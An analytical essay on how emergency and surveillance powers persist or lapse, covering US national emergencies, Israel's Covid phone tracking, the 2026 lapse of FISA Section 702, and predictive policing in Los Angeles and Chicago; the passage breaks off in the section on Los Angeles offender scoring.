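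The oldest national emergency still in force is the one Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency for the 47th time in November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) gives the reason that relations "have not yet normalized". Republicans have signed 26 of the renewals and Democrats 21. Presidents of both parties have also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 2001, which allows a president to call up reservists. Republicans have signed 13 of its 25 renewals and Democrats 12. Zhang (2026) reports the latest in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

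Emergencies that please only one party, by contrast, often end when the other party takes the presidency. Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back. Trump declared an emergency in 2020 to impose sanctions over the International Criminal Court, Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump declared another in 2025. Biden's emergency over violence in the West Bank, which he used mainly against Israeli settlers, lasted until Trump's second inauguration.

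In the model's terms, these presidents ended the tool they inherited because they gained nothing from it and could do so with a signature, even though the other party was likely to restore it. Both parties use sanctions on drug traffickers and the government of North Korea, so those emergencies accumulate. The ratchet is therefore strongest for powers that the parties don't fight over.

Until recently, most US national emergencies were a formality needed to impose sanctions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president freeze foreigners' property and block trade with them, but only after declaring an emergency. A president who wants to sanction officials in Mali has to declare an emergency about Mali, so 47 emergencies may mean little more than 47 sanctions programmes. But *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), a critical analysis by a lawyer at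 an environmental law centre, counts presidential orders that mention an emergency and don't rely on IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued roughly as many of these as any other president this century issued in his whole time in office. The count depends on a word search, so it misses some uses and probably includes some trivial ones.

New declarations have also become more frequent. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to a *New York Times* analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump declared eleven in the first 17 months of his second term. In August 2026 he declared another, over the electricity grid, in *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026).

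### The tariff ruling and what it left alone

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. The American Society of International Law lists rates of up to 25% on Canadian and Mexican goods, up to 145% on some Chinese goods, and a baseline of 10% on goods from all other countries. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress and the statute does not delegate that power.

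The ruling affected more than $130 billion in tariffs already collected, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps them at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them. The president thus kept a smaller tariff power, and unlike the emergency tariffs, tariffs imposed under it end if Congress does nothing.

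The Court did not end the emergencies. On 24 March, a month after losing the case, Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. Diamond explains that courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question that judges shouldn't answer. They will, however, examine whether a statute allows the particular thing a president did. They stopped Biden from cancelling some $400 billion of student debt under the Covid emergency on similar grounds, so this limit applies to presidents of both parties.

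Judicial review fails where a statute requires only a declaration. For example, the energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office let him waive limits in the Defense Production Act on how the government directs investment in industry. The waiver has no other condition, so a judge has almost no standard for reviewing it.

In 2018 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign interference in US elections as a basis for sanctions, and Biden renewed it every year of his presidency. In April 2026 Diamond reported that activists close to the administration were urging the White House to use emergency powers to take federal control of elections. *Despite President Trump's Claims of Foreign Election Interference* (Herman, 2026), written for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the Constitution gives a president no basis for this. Biden's renewals kept the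 election emergency in effect for his successor, though they did not create the authority the activists wanted.

Repairing the act would mean having emergencies end unless Congress passes a resolution renewing them, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from the Texas Republican Chip Roy, would do. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger majority for each successive renewal. A similar Senate bill had 18 Republican cosponsors in 2019 but never became law. It exempted emergencies under IEEPA, which then made up all but three of the 34. *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urges Congress to take the opportunity for reform it now has, after the midterm elections. A president can veto limits on emergency powers just as he can veto the end of an emergency, so the reform needs either two thirds of both houses or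 a president willing to give up some power.

### Phone tracking in Israel

Israel has been in a declared state of emergency since 1948. Its parliament, the Knesset, renews the declaration for up to a year at a time, and while it lasts the cabinet can issue regulations that override ordinary statutes for up to three months. The Shin Bet, the domestic security service, already had the data it would need for pandemic tracking. Under a 2002 law, it collects phone company records showing who called whom and which antennas each phone was near, for use against terrorism and espionage.

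In March 2020 Benjamin Netanyahu was leading a caretaker government after three inconclusive elections. A Knesset committee chaired by Gabi Ashkenazi, from the rival Blue and White party, was examining a plan to use this system against Covid and declined to approve it quickly. On the night of 16–17 March, the cabinet instead adopted the plan through emergency regulations.

The Health Ministry gave the Shin Bet the details of each confirmed patient. The service reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous two weeks and listed the phones that seemed to have been close by for about 15 minutes or more. The ministry then texted the owners an order to isolate. The tracking affected supporters of every party, unlike most tools that factions build with rivals in mind.

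Civil liberties groups, the journalists' union and others petitioned the High Court. On 26 April 2020 the court accepted that the cabinet could act alone in the first weeks of an unfamiliar pandemic, but ruled that it could not continue the phone tracking past the end of the month unless it began legislating. The justices were clearly uneasy about using a security service to track people who meant the state no harm.

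The government let the tracking stop in June, when cases were low. The Shin Bet's director, Nadav Argaman, had reportedly told ministers that he didn't want the task written into law, though agencies more often fight to keep a new power. After cases rose, the Knesset authorized the tracking in July through a law with an expiry date. By then Blue and White, which had slowed the plan in March, had joined Netanyahu's governing coalition, which enacted the law, and Ashkenazi was foreign minister.

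The tracking produced poor results. The ministry ordered about 30,000 people to isolate within days of the tracking's return in July 2020, and many people called its hotline to say they had been at home alone. Phone records can place someone in a building but can't show that a wall or a floor separated them from the patient. In October 2020 the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, reported that 3.5% of the contacts the Shin Bet had identified turned out to be infected, compared with 24% of those human investigators had found. If the July group was typical, about 29,000 of the 30,000 people ordered to isolate were not infected. The gap between the two methods is partly due to patients tending to name the people they live with, who are the most likely to catch the disease. The tracking could also find contacts whom patients couldn't have named, such as strangers on a bus.

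On 1 March 2021 the High Court ruled that tracking every patient's contacts was disproportionate. From mid-March, the government could use phone tracking only for patients who wouldn't cooperate with investigators or who reported no contacts. By then Israel had thousands of human contact tracers and was vaccinating faster than almost any other country.

In June 2021 an eight-party coalition under Naftali Bennett replaced Netanyahu's government. Bennett had been defence minister in the cabinet that first approved the phone tracking. His health minister, Nitzan Horowitz, led the left-wing party Meretz, which had opposed it. On 27 November, a day after Israel announced its first case of the Omicron variant, the new government brought the tracking back by emergency regulations, the method Netanyahu had used. It limited the tracking to Omicron cases and let the regulations lapse on 2 December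 instead of taking a law to the Knesset.

Some former opponents therefore used the power once they were in government, for less than a week and on narrower terms. They could have asked for more, but further use required a vote in the Knesset, whereas an American president in the same position would only have had to publish a notice. The Israeli rule put the burden on those who wanted to continue, and ministers faced the vote knowing that the method had performed badly and that their coalition was divided about it.

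The authority to trace patients ended, so there was no ratchet in who could be tracked or for what purpose. But the cabinet had learned how quickly it could turn the system on, and the second time it took a day. The database also continued as before, because the pandemic law had governed only one use of the data and not its collection. In May 2021, during clashes at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem, the Shin Bet used phone location data to text Palestinians that it had identified them as taking part in violence and would hold them accountable. Some recipients had not been involved. The service could have sent those texts without Covid, since it already had the database under the 2002 law.

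### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

The US and Israel alone can't show what usually happens under emergency powers. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. It compares years with and without a state of emergency, using ratings of democratic institutions from V-Dem, a research project that surveys country experts. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline in years with a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four in a hundred democracies declined in an ordinary year (an invented number), seven in a hundred would decline in a year under an emergency.

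Selection is an obvious problem, because a leader who already means to weaken the courts and the press has more reason to declare an emergency. The emergency may therefore be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. Turkey's government declared an emergency after the failed coup of July 2016. The emergency lasted two years, and the government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree, but Turkey's democracy ratings had already been falling for years. A war or a wave of terrorism can also cause both the emergency and the decline. Controlling for differences between countries doesn't remove either problem, because a government's intentions and the dangers it faces can change from year to year.

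Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) scores constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it then gains. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency provisions. Their companion paper, *You Don't Always Get What You'd Expect* (2018), studies the aftermath of natural disasters, which reduces selection bias because leaders don't choose when disasters happen and most inherit their constitution. Disasters of a given severity killed more people where an emergency gave the executive more power, and human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier.

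They had expected the extra powers to save lives, and they suggest that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. A simpler explanation for the deaths could be that countries whose constitutions favour the executive also have worse hospitals and building inspectors, which statistical controls capture only roughly. The finding on rights is easier to believe because it fits the mechanism, in which governments declare emergencies more often when doing so is easier.

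Selection also doesn't show that emergency powers are harmless. If leaders who want to weaken democracy seek out emergencies, that is a reason to make emergencies hard to declare and harder to prolong, unless those leaders could get the same powers another way. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, notes that many constitutions let a head of state suspend rights by declaring an emergency, whereas an American president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress. A leader with a loyal legislature can get the same powers through ordinary law without declaring an emergency.

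France did a milder version of this. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency, and parliament extended it six times. Emmanuel Macron, elected in 2017, ended it that autumn, but only after parliament had moved reduced versions of its main powers into ordinary law, including restrictions on the movements of people whom officials considered dangerous and searches of homes with a judge's approval. Those provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed the expiry and then made them permanent in July 2021. A dataset of declared emergencies would miss these lasting powers because it would record the French emergency as ending in 2017.

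## Section 702: a US surveillance law that lapsed in 2026

Congress gave Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) an expiry date when it passed the law in 2008, and set a new one at every renewal. When France's emergency provisions were due to expire, its parliament made them permanent. The US Congress could not agree on what to do about Section 702, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026.

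### How the surveillance works

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate investigation found that the executive branch had spied on Americans for their political views. Under its original rules, the government must persuade the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. After the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration considered this too burdensome and collected international communications without going to the court. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes what followed. The programme came to light in 2005, the court approved a version of it in January 2007, and in May the court insisted on judging every target itself. Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 in July 2008, so the agencies were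 using much of the power before any statute allowed it.

Under Section 702, a court gives one approval a year instead of deciding on each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that names the kinds of intelligence they want and sets rules for choosing targets, storing messages and searching them. If the court approves it, analysts at the NSA and the FBI choose the targets. A target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have foreign intelligence. The analysts enter the target's email address or phone number, and American communications companies must hand over the messages.

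US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees them. The first report in the series gave a figure of 89,138 for 2013. Surveillance rules that require a court order for each person covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were US citizens or permanent residents.

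The agencies may not target Americans under Section 702. But when a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the NSA gets the cousin's messages too, and an FBI agent can later search the database for the cousin's name without a warrant. The government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it holds.

An official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), reports that the FBI searched for Americans 119,383 times in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The figure for 2021 was nearly three million, much of it from one large cyberattack investigation. Until that year the FBI's software searched the Section 702 database by default whenever an agent with access ran a query. Afterwards the agent had to opt in. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's approval rules into law and barred most searches that look only for evidence of an ordinary crime. One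 exception covers material that prosecutors may have to give a defendant, and searches under that exception rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025. Goitein (2026) argued in testimony to Congress that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the true total may be much higher.

The same 2024 law also added drug trafficking to the subjects the agencies may collect on and required more companies to help, including many with access to communications equipment. When Section 702 lapsed, it reached more people and companies than in 2008, but the FBI had less freedom to search the collected data for Americans.

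### The argument over a warrant

Since 2008 the main dispute has been whether the FBI should need a judge's approval before it searches the Section 702 database for an American's messages. Opponents of a warrant rule argue that the government already holds the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the search to an FBI agent reading a suspect's tax return, which needs no warrant because the government already has the return. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search of the database is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares the phrase "warrantless surveillance" to calling a microwave oven unlicensed, which is true but irrelevant if no law requires a licence.

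Another objection is practical. An agent who finds an American company on a list of a foreign hacker's victims may want to search for its name in order to warn it, but no judge could find probable cause against a company that has done nothing wrong.

The tax analogy is weaker than it looks, because a taxpayer sends the return to the government, while the cousin in Chicago wrote only to a relative. The government can collect messages without individual warrants because the target is a foreigner abroad. Supporters of a warrant rule object to using that exception to read the messages of someone it doesn't cover. Other courts have disagreed with the surveillance court. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that searching the database can be a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a trial judge in the same case found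 that some of the searches had needed a warrant, but she did not exclude the evidence.

The surveillance court's records helped the campaigners most, because they showed that the FBI had searched for people on both the left and the right. An opinion the government released in May 2023 described searches for 133 people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

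Defenders answer that these cases came before the FBI changed its rules, and that 98.9% of reviewed searches for Americans now comply. If that rate held for all 7,413 searches in 2025, about 80 broke the rules. The reviewers work for the FBI and the Justice Department, so a sceptic may discount the compliance rate, but the fall in searches is too large to dismiss.

That decline also weakens the claim that a warrant rule would be unworkable. The rule would have required about 330 applications a day in 2022 and about 20 in 2025. A proposal by Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee would reduce the burden further by requiring an order only when a search finds messages and the agent wants to read them. The tied amendment of 2024 made exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity work, which would cover most warnings to victims. Under all of these proposals, agencies could still search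 for foreigners without a warrant.

### Buying data instead

Even under a strict warrant rule, the agencies could still buy information about Americans. Phone apps and advertising networks pass records of people's movements and browsing to data brokers, which collect and resell personal information. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to demand a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government lawyers have interpreted the ruling as not covering purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it had searched purchased location data from Americans' phones without a warrant five times in two and a half years. In 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the contents of messages.

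Officials argue that it would be odd to bar American agencies from buying data that any advertiser or foreign government can buy. Critics reply that advertisers can't arrest anyone, and that buying the data lets agencies avoid the judicial approval that *Carpenter* requires. On 17 April 2024, five days after it voted to renew Section 702, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass a bill that would have ended most such purchases. The Senate never voted on it. Civil liberties groups again demanded these limits in a letter to Congress in November 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

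These purchases never depended on Section 702, so its lapse does not affect them. Brokers do not normally sell the text of private emails, so buying data can't replace the whole programme. Deleting an archive of people's movements is one of the better safeguards against a hostile successor, but the market weakens it because the next government can buy the data if anyone is selling a copy.

### How the parties voted

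The House has voted on five long-term versions of the law. The figures for 2008 come from The Washington Times (2008), those for 2012 from ProPublica's *House Vote 569*, and those for 2024 from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 12, 2024* (2024). New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) gives the number of members who broke with their party in 2026. Two of the 2026 totals could be off by one vote because the House has one independent.

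| Vote | President | Result | Republicans for–against | Democrats for–against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Bush (R) | 293–129 | 188–1 (99% for) | 105–128 (45% for) |
| September 2012 | Obama (D) | 301–118 | 227–7 (97%) | 74–111 (40%) |
| January 2018 | Trump (R) | 256–164 | 191–45 (81%) | 65–119 (35%) |
| April 2024 | Biden (D) | 273–147 | 126–88 (59%) | 147–59 (71%) |
| April 2026 | Trump (R) | 235–191 | 192 or 193–22 (90%) | 42–168 or 169 (20%) |

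The claim that each party supports the law when it holds the presidency fits the last two votes well, but not the earlier ones. In 2012, under Barack Obama, almost every Republican voted to renew the law, and fewer Democrats supported it than had under Bush. Republican support had also slipped by 2018, although Donald Trump was in office.

Part of the explanation is probably that Republicans came to see themselves as possible targets. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained court orders to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, and in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications. Those orders came under the older part of FISA, in which a judge approves each target, so a warrant rule for Section 702 would not have prevented them. Trump did not make that distinction when he told Republicans to "KILL FISA" two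 days before the 2024 vote, but by 2026 his White House wanted a renewal without changes.

Democratic support had fallen from 71% to 20% by April 2026, even though the 2024 bill's reforms were still law and the new bill added others. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) count more than 50 reforms in the 2024 bill, which Democrats could give as their reason for backing it. The Record's *Democratic support for surveillance powers will be 'heavier lift' next time* (2025) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on that committee, predicted in November 2025 that his colleagues would be less willing to renew the law.

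The parties also switched positions on requiring a warrant. In 2018, under Trump, the House voted 233 to 183 against a package of limits that included a warrant rule, with most Democrats in favour and most Republicans against. In 2024, under Joe Biden, Republicans voted 128 to 86 for a warrant amendment and Democrats voted 126 to 84 against it. The 2018 package was broader, so the comparison isn't exact, but the change of president very likely made a difference.

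Some members held the same position under presidents of both parties. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no in February 2008, when the Senate passed its version by 68 to 29, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008). He voted no again in 2012, 2018 and 2024, under two Democratic presidents and one Republican. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, voted against renewal under Trump in 2018 and under Biden in 2024. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported the programme under Biden and continued to support it under Trump until June 2026.

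### From a tied vote to a lapse

The warrant amendment failed on 12 April 2024 in a tied vote, 212 to 212. Speaker Mike Johnson voted against it. He had been more critical of the FBI's searches as an ordinary member of the Judiciary Committee, but said classified briefings had since given him a different perspective. If one opponent had voted yes, the House would have sent the Senate a warrant rule.

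Republican critics won a renewal of two years instead of five. Some said openly that this would let Trump rewrite the law if he won that November. Trump won, but he no longer shared their complaint and wanted to keep the law as it was. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the White House was pressing for a "clean extension", meaning one without new limits.

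Unlike some other Republicans, Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, was still calling for a warrant rule in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Embattled US Spy Law Up for Renewal Revives Call for Warrants* (2025). Democratic leaders did not tell their members how to vote. The Intercept (2026) obtained the notice in which the party's whip, Katherine Clark, explained that Himes wanted a renewal without changes and that Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wanted further reforms.

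Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April. On the night of 16–17 April, Republican defections blocked a five-year extension and then an 18-month one. The rebels wanted a warrant rule, tighter limits on searches and heavier penalties, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority*. The House then agreed, without a recorded vote, to extend the law to 30 April (Caldwell, 2026, *FISA Spy Powers Vote a Late-Night Trainwreck on House Floor*).

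On 29 April Johnson got a three-year bill through the House without a warrant rule. According to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 502* (2026), the bill instead let only certain FBI lawyers, and no longer supervisors, approve a search for an American, required the office of the director of national intelligence to review every such search each month, and set criminal penalties for agents who knowingly broke the rules. It also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, an unrelated measure that mattered to some of the Republican holdouts. Raskin objected that the bill relied on the administration to report its own abuses.

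The Senate did not pass it. On 30 April the House voted 261 to 111 for a second short extension, to 12 June. Republicans supported it 166 to 26 and Democrats 94 to 85, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 30, 2026* (2026). About half the Democrats who voted were therefore willing to let Trump's agencies keep the surveillance power for another six weeks.

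In early June Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency, had never worked in intelligence and had pressed the Justice Department to prosecute the president's opponents, according to the news site Common Dreams. Warner and many other Senate Democrats withdrew their support for an extension. Himes told reporters that giving Pulte access to the database was like putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy" (The Washington Times, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198, with seven Democrats in favour. The same day Himes and Raskin, who had disagreed in April, joined their party's leaders in signing the *Statement from House Democratic Leadership and Ranking Members Himes and Raskin* (Jeffries, Clark and colleagues, 2026). They called the programme critical but refused to renew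 it without significant reforms.

The case that Pulte's appointment alone caused the law to lapse is weak. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant rule, points out that Johnson had failed twice to pass a renewal before the appointment, and that seven Republicans helped block the Senate's bill on 5 June. It also notes that the FBI director, Kash Patel, and the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, already had access to the data. The Center thinks both had misused their offices against Trump's opponents. On that view, Democrats who trusted the system in April had no new reason to distrust it in June.

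But the director also signs the yearly certification with the attorney general, and the House's April bill would have had his office review FBI searches every month. With Pulte in charge, the bill's main new safeguard would have depended on the man Democrats feared. Without his appointment, Congress would probably have passed another short extension, because 94 Democrats had voted for the last one.

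### Why the collection continues

Section 702 includes a transition clause that keeps any order, authorisation or directive in force on the law's expiry date in force until its own end date. The surveillance court reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, a month before the law was first due to expire. The Brennan Center calculates that this certification runs until 17 March 2027. The court's order is still secret, and Wyden read into the Senate's record a letter from Warner and the Intelligence Committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, asking the administration to publish it.

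Companies must keep handing over messages in the meantime. Some members of Congress worried that a company might stop and argue that an expired law couldn't bind it. McDaniel reports that people on all sides expect that argument to fail in court. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes a 2008 precedent under the temporary law that preceded Section 702. After that law expired, the surveillance court held that it could still force a company, later identified as Yahoo, to comply with an earlier directive. The clause also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, so they have little to gain by refusing.

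The clause prevents an abrupt stop, which is a reasonable aim when some of the targets may be planning attacks. But it also meant that the power did not end at Congress's deadline. Himes had warned that "even a couple of days of going dark" would be a huge risk, but collection continued without interruption. Because the court's yearly approval comes shortly before the expiry date, the government can count on most of another year of collection whatever Congress does. That makes a lapse less dangerous, but it also gives nobody much reason to compromise quickly.

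After the certification ends, the government will generally have to return to the older FISA rules and show probable cause for each target. It couldn't do that for anything like 350,000 people. The agencies could still collect intelligence outside the United States, since Section 702 does not govern that collection. On 6 June Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order would return the programme to roughly its position in 2001, when it rested on a president's claim of authority and no statute.

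### The plan to renew it before January

After the November midterms, supporters of the law in both parties concluded they should renew it before the new Democratic majorities took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year, said Congress should renew the law before January because otherwise it would pass "a very different 702". The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would put lives at risk.

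Himes was about to have more influence over the law than ever, but he preferred to let the outgoing Republican majority settle it. That makes sense for a committee leader who thinks the programme works and expects his own colleagues to damage it, but not for a party trying to bind a president it distrusts. On 12 November more than 25 civil society groups urged Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill, arguing that members would get neither a proper debate nor a separate vote.

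On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and an account published on 4 December still treated the question as open. If they leave it out, the new Congress will have until mid-March to agree on terms. A Democratic majority could then offer Trump a renewal with a warrant rule. If he vetoed it, he would lose the programme when the certification ran out. By contrast, a president who vetoes a resolution to end an emergency keeps the emergency in force.

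## Predictive policing in Los Angeles, Chicago and Santa Cruz

Collection under Section 702 continued after the law expired, but predictive policing seems to have been cut back. Police in Los Angeles and Chicago switched off their best-known prediction systems in 2019 and 2020, although no law required them to, and Santa Cruz, California, then banned the practice. Predictive policing should therefore be the likeliest recent counterexample to the idea that enforcement powers only grow.

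Democrats held the mayor's office in Los Angeles and Chicago throughout this period, and Santa Cruz, whose council is officially nonpartisan, votes heavily Democratic. The dispute over predictive policing was among police chiefs, mayors, auditors, activists and council factions. Many of the people affected were Black and Latino residents whose votes Democratic mayors rely on, so the party couldn't easily ignore the harm.

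### Forecasting places

PredPol, the best-known system, came out of work by the mathematician George Mohler and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham. They borrowed a model from earthquake science, in which each quake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Property crime behaves a little like this, because a burglar who succeeds on one street tends to come back. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divide a police district into squares 150 metres across and estimate the rate of crime in each square at time *t* as

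*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the square's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum adds a term for each earlier crime in the square, where *tᵢ* is the time of that crime. Each crime triggers an average of *θ* further crimes, and *ω* determines how fast the effect fades. If a square has a background rate of ten crimes a year, *μ* is about 0.027 a day. If *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 (invented values), a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 a day, which raises the estimated risk by two thirds. Three weeks later it adds only 0.002.

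Every morning the program recalculates, ranks the squares and puts the top 20 for each shift on a map. Officers go to those squares when they have time between calls.

Mohler and colleagues first tested the program's accuracy against a human crime analyst's. Each picked 20 squares per shift, and the researchers scored the picks on days when officers weren't following them. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the program's squares contained 4.7% of burglaries and car crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. Random squares would have contained 1%. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, the program's squares contained 9.8% and the analyst's 6.8%.

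In the field test, officers in three Los Angeles divisions got either the program's map or an analyst's, chosen at random each day. The maps looked identical, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. Over 510 test days, patrols that used the program's maps cut crime by an average of 7.4%. Patrols that used the analysts' maps had less than half that effect, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

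The trial was carefully designed, and randomising days avoided the need to compare districts that differ. But Mohler and Brantingham founded the company that sold the software, and two of their co-authors worked for the police forces in the trial. The program's squares also changed much less than the word "predictive" suggests. In Southwest, 97% were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later. The Los Angeles analysts tended to focus on the past week's crimes, so part of the program's advantage may simply be that it used a whole year of data.

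In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own statistical model of property crime by block, and RAND, a policy research institute, evaluated a trial of it. Three districts received maps of the blocks the model rated riskiest, and three received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations. Crime didn't fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, so it is weak evidence against forecasting.

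Results from later trials fall in between. Ratcliffe (2020) found lower property crime in Philadelphia where marked cars patrolled the predicted squares, though the squares were so small that the study had little statistical power. In Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) found small but significant reductions, and only foot patrols reduced serious violence. The way officers police a place may matter as much as how they choose it.

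*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), from the news outlet The Markup, examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. The analysis excluded every predicted area that an officer had visited, since the patrol might have prevented a crime. Only Plainfield had given The Markup enough patrol records to do this, according to its *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

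The Plainfield figure is the share of squares that had a crime, while the 4.7% in Los Angeles is the share of crimes that fell inside the squares. On the Plainfield measure, the developers' own trial doesn't look much better, with 46 crimes in roughly 4,680 squares, or about 1%. Burglary on a given block in a given shift is rare, so nearly every visit to a predicted square will find nothing, even if the forecast is twice as good as a human's. Whether the visits are worth making depends on how much crime they deter, which is much harder to measure than hits.

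The evidence on race is also incomplete. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions and found that the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions tended to be whiter and richer. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the Santa Cruz weekly Good Times, for *Was It Racist?*, that the software used reports of crime and never arrests, and left out drug offences because officers find those wherever they look. Those exclusions remove the crudest feedback loop, but they don't establish whether residents of different neighbourhoods report crime equally often, or what officers do when they arrive expecting a criminal.

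### Scoring people

From 2012, Chicago police ranked people using a series of models known mainly as the Strategic Subject List, which they developed with $3.8 million in federal grants. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department sent records without names to the Illinois Institute of Technology, whose researchers estimated each person's chance of shooting someone or being shot in the next 18 months. The department then matched the scores back to names. The inputs included age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and weapons, and how often the person had been a victim of a shooting or assault. One version also counted drug arrests and gang membership.

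Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. An arrest for speeding was enough, and an arrest counted even if a court later acquitted the person. Gunshot victims with no arrests did not get a score.

Several senior officers told the inspector general that the scores were used only to choose people for visits, where police would warn them and offer social services. But police directives also listed the scores as a tool for tougher prosecution of repeat offenders and for a gang strategy. Officers included them in arrest reports, and the county sheriff had access to them. Use of the scores had expanded within a single department, and some of its commanders hadn't noticed. One commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16% as members.

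*Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the 2013 pilot, when the list held only 426 people, by comparing them with similar people who weren't on it. Listed people were just as likely to be shot, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting, perhaps because detectives used the list to look for suspects. By the time the study came out, the department was using the fifth version of its model, which nobody evaluated, so it could answer that the bad result concerned an old version.

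Los Angeles had its own system for scoring people, the chronic offender programme of Operation LASER. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes how it worked. Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest, and a violent crime on record, plus one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Each participating area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers.

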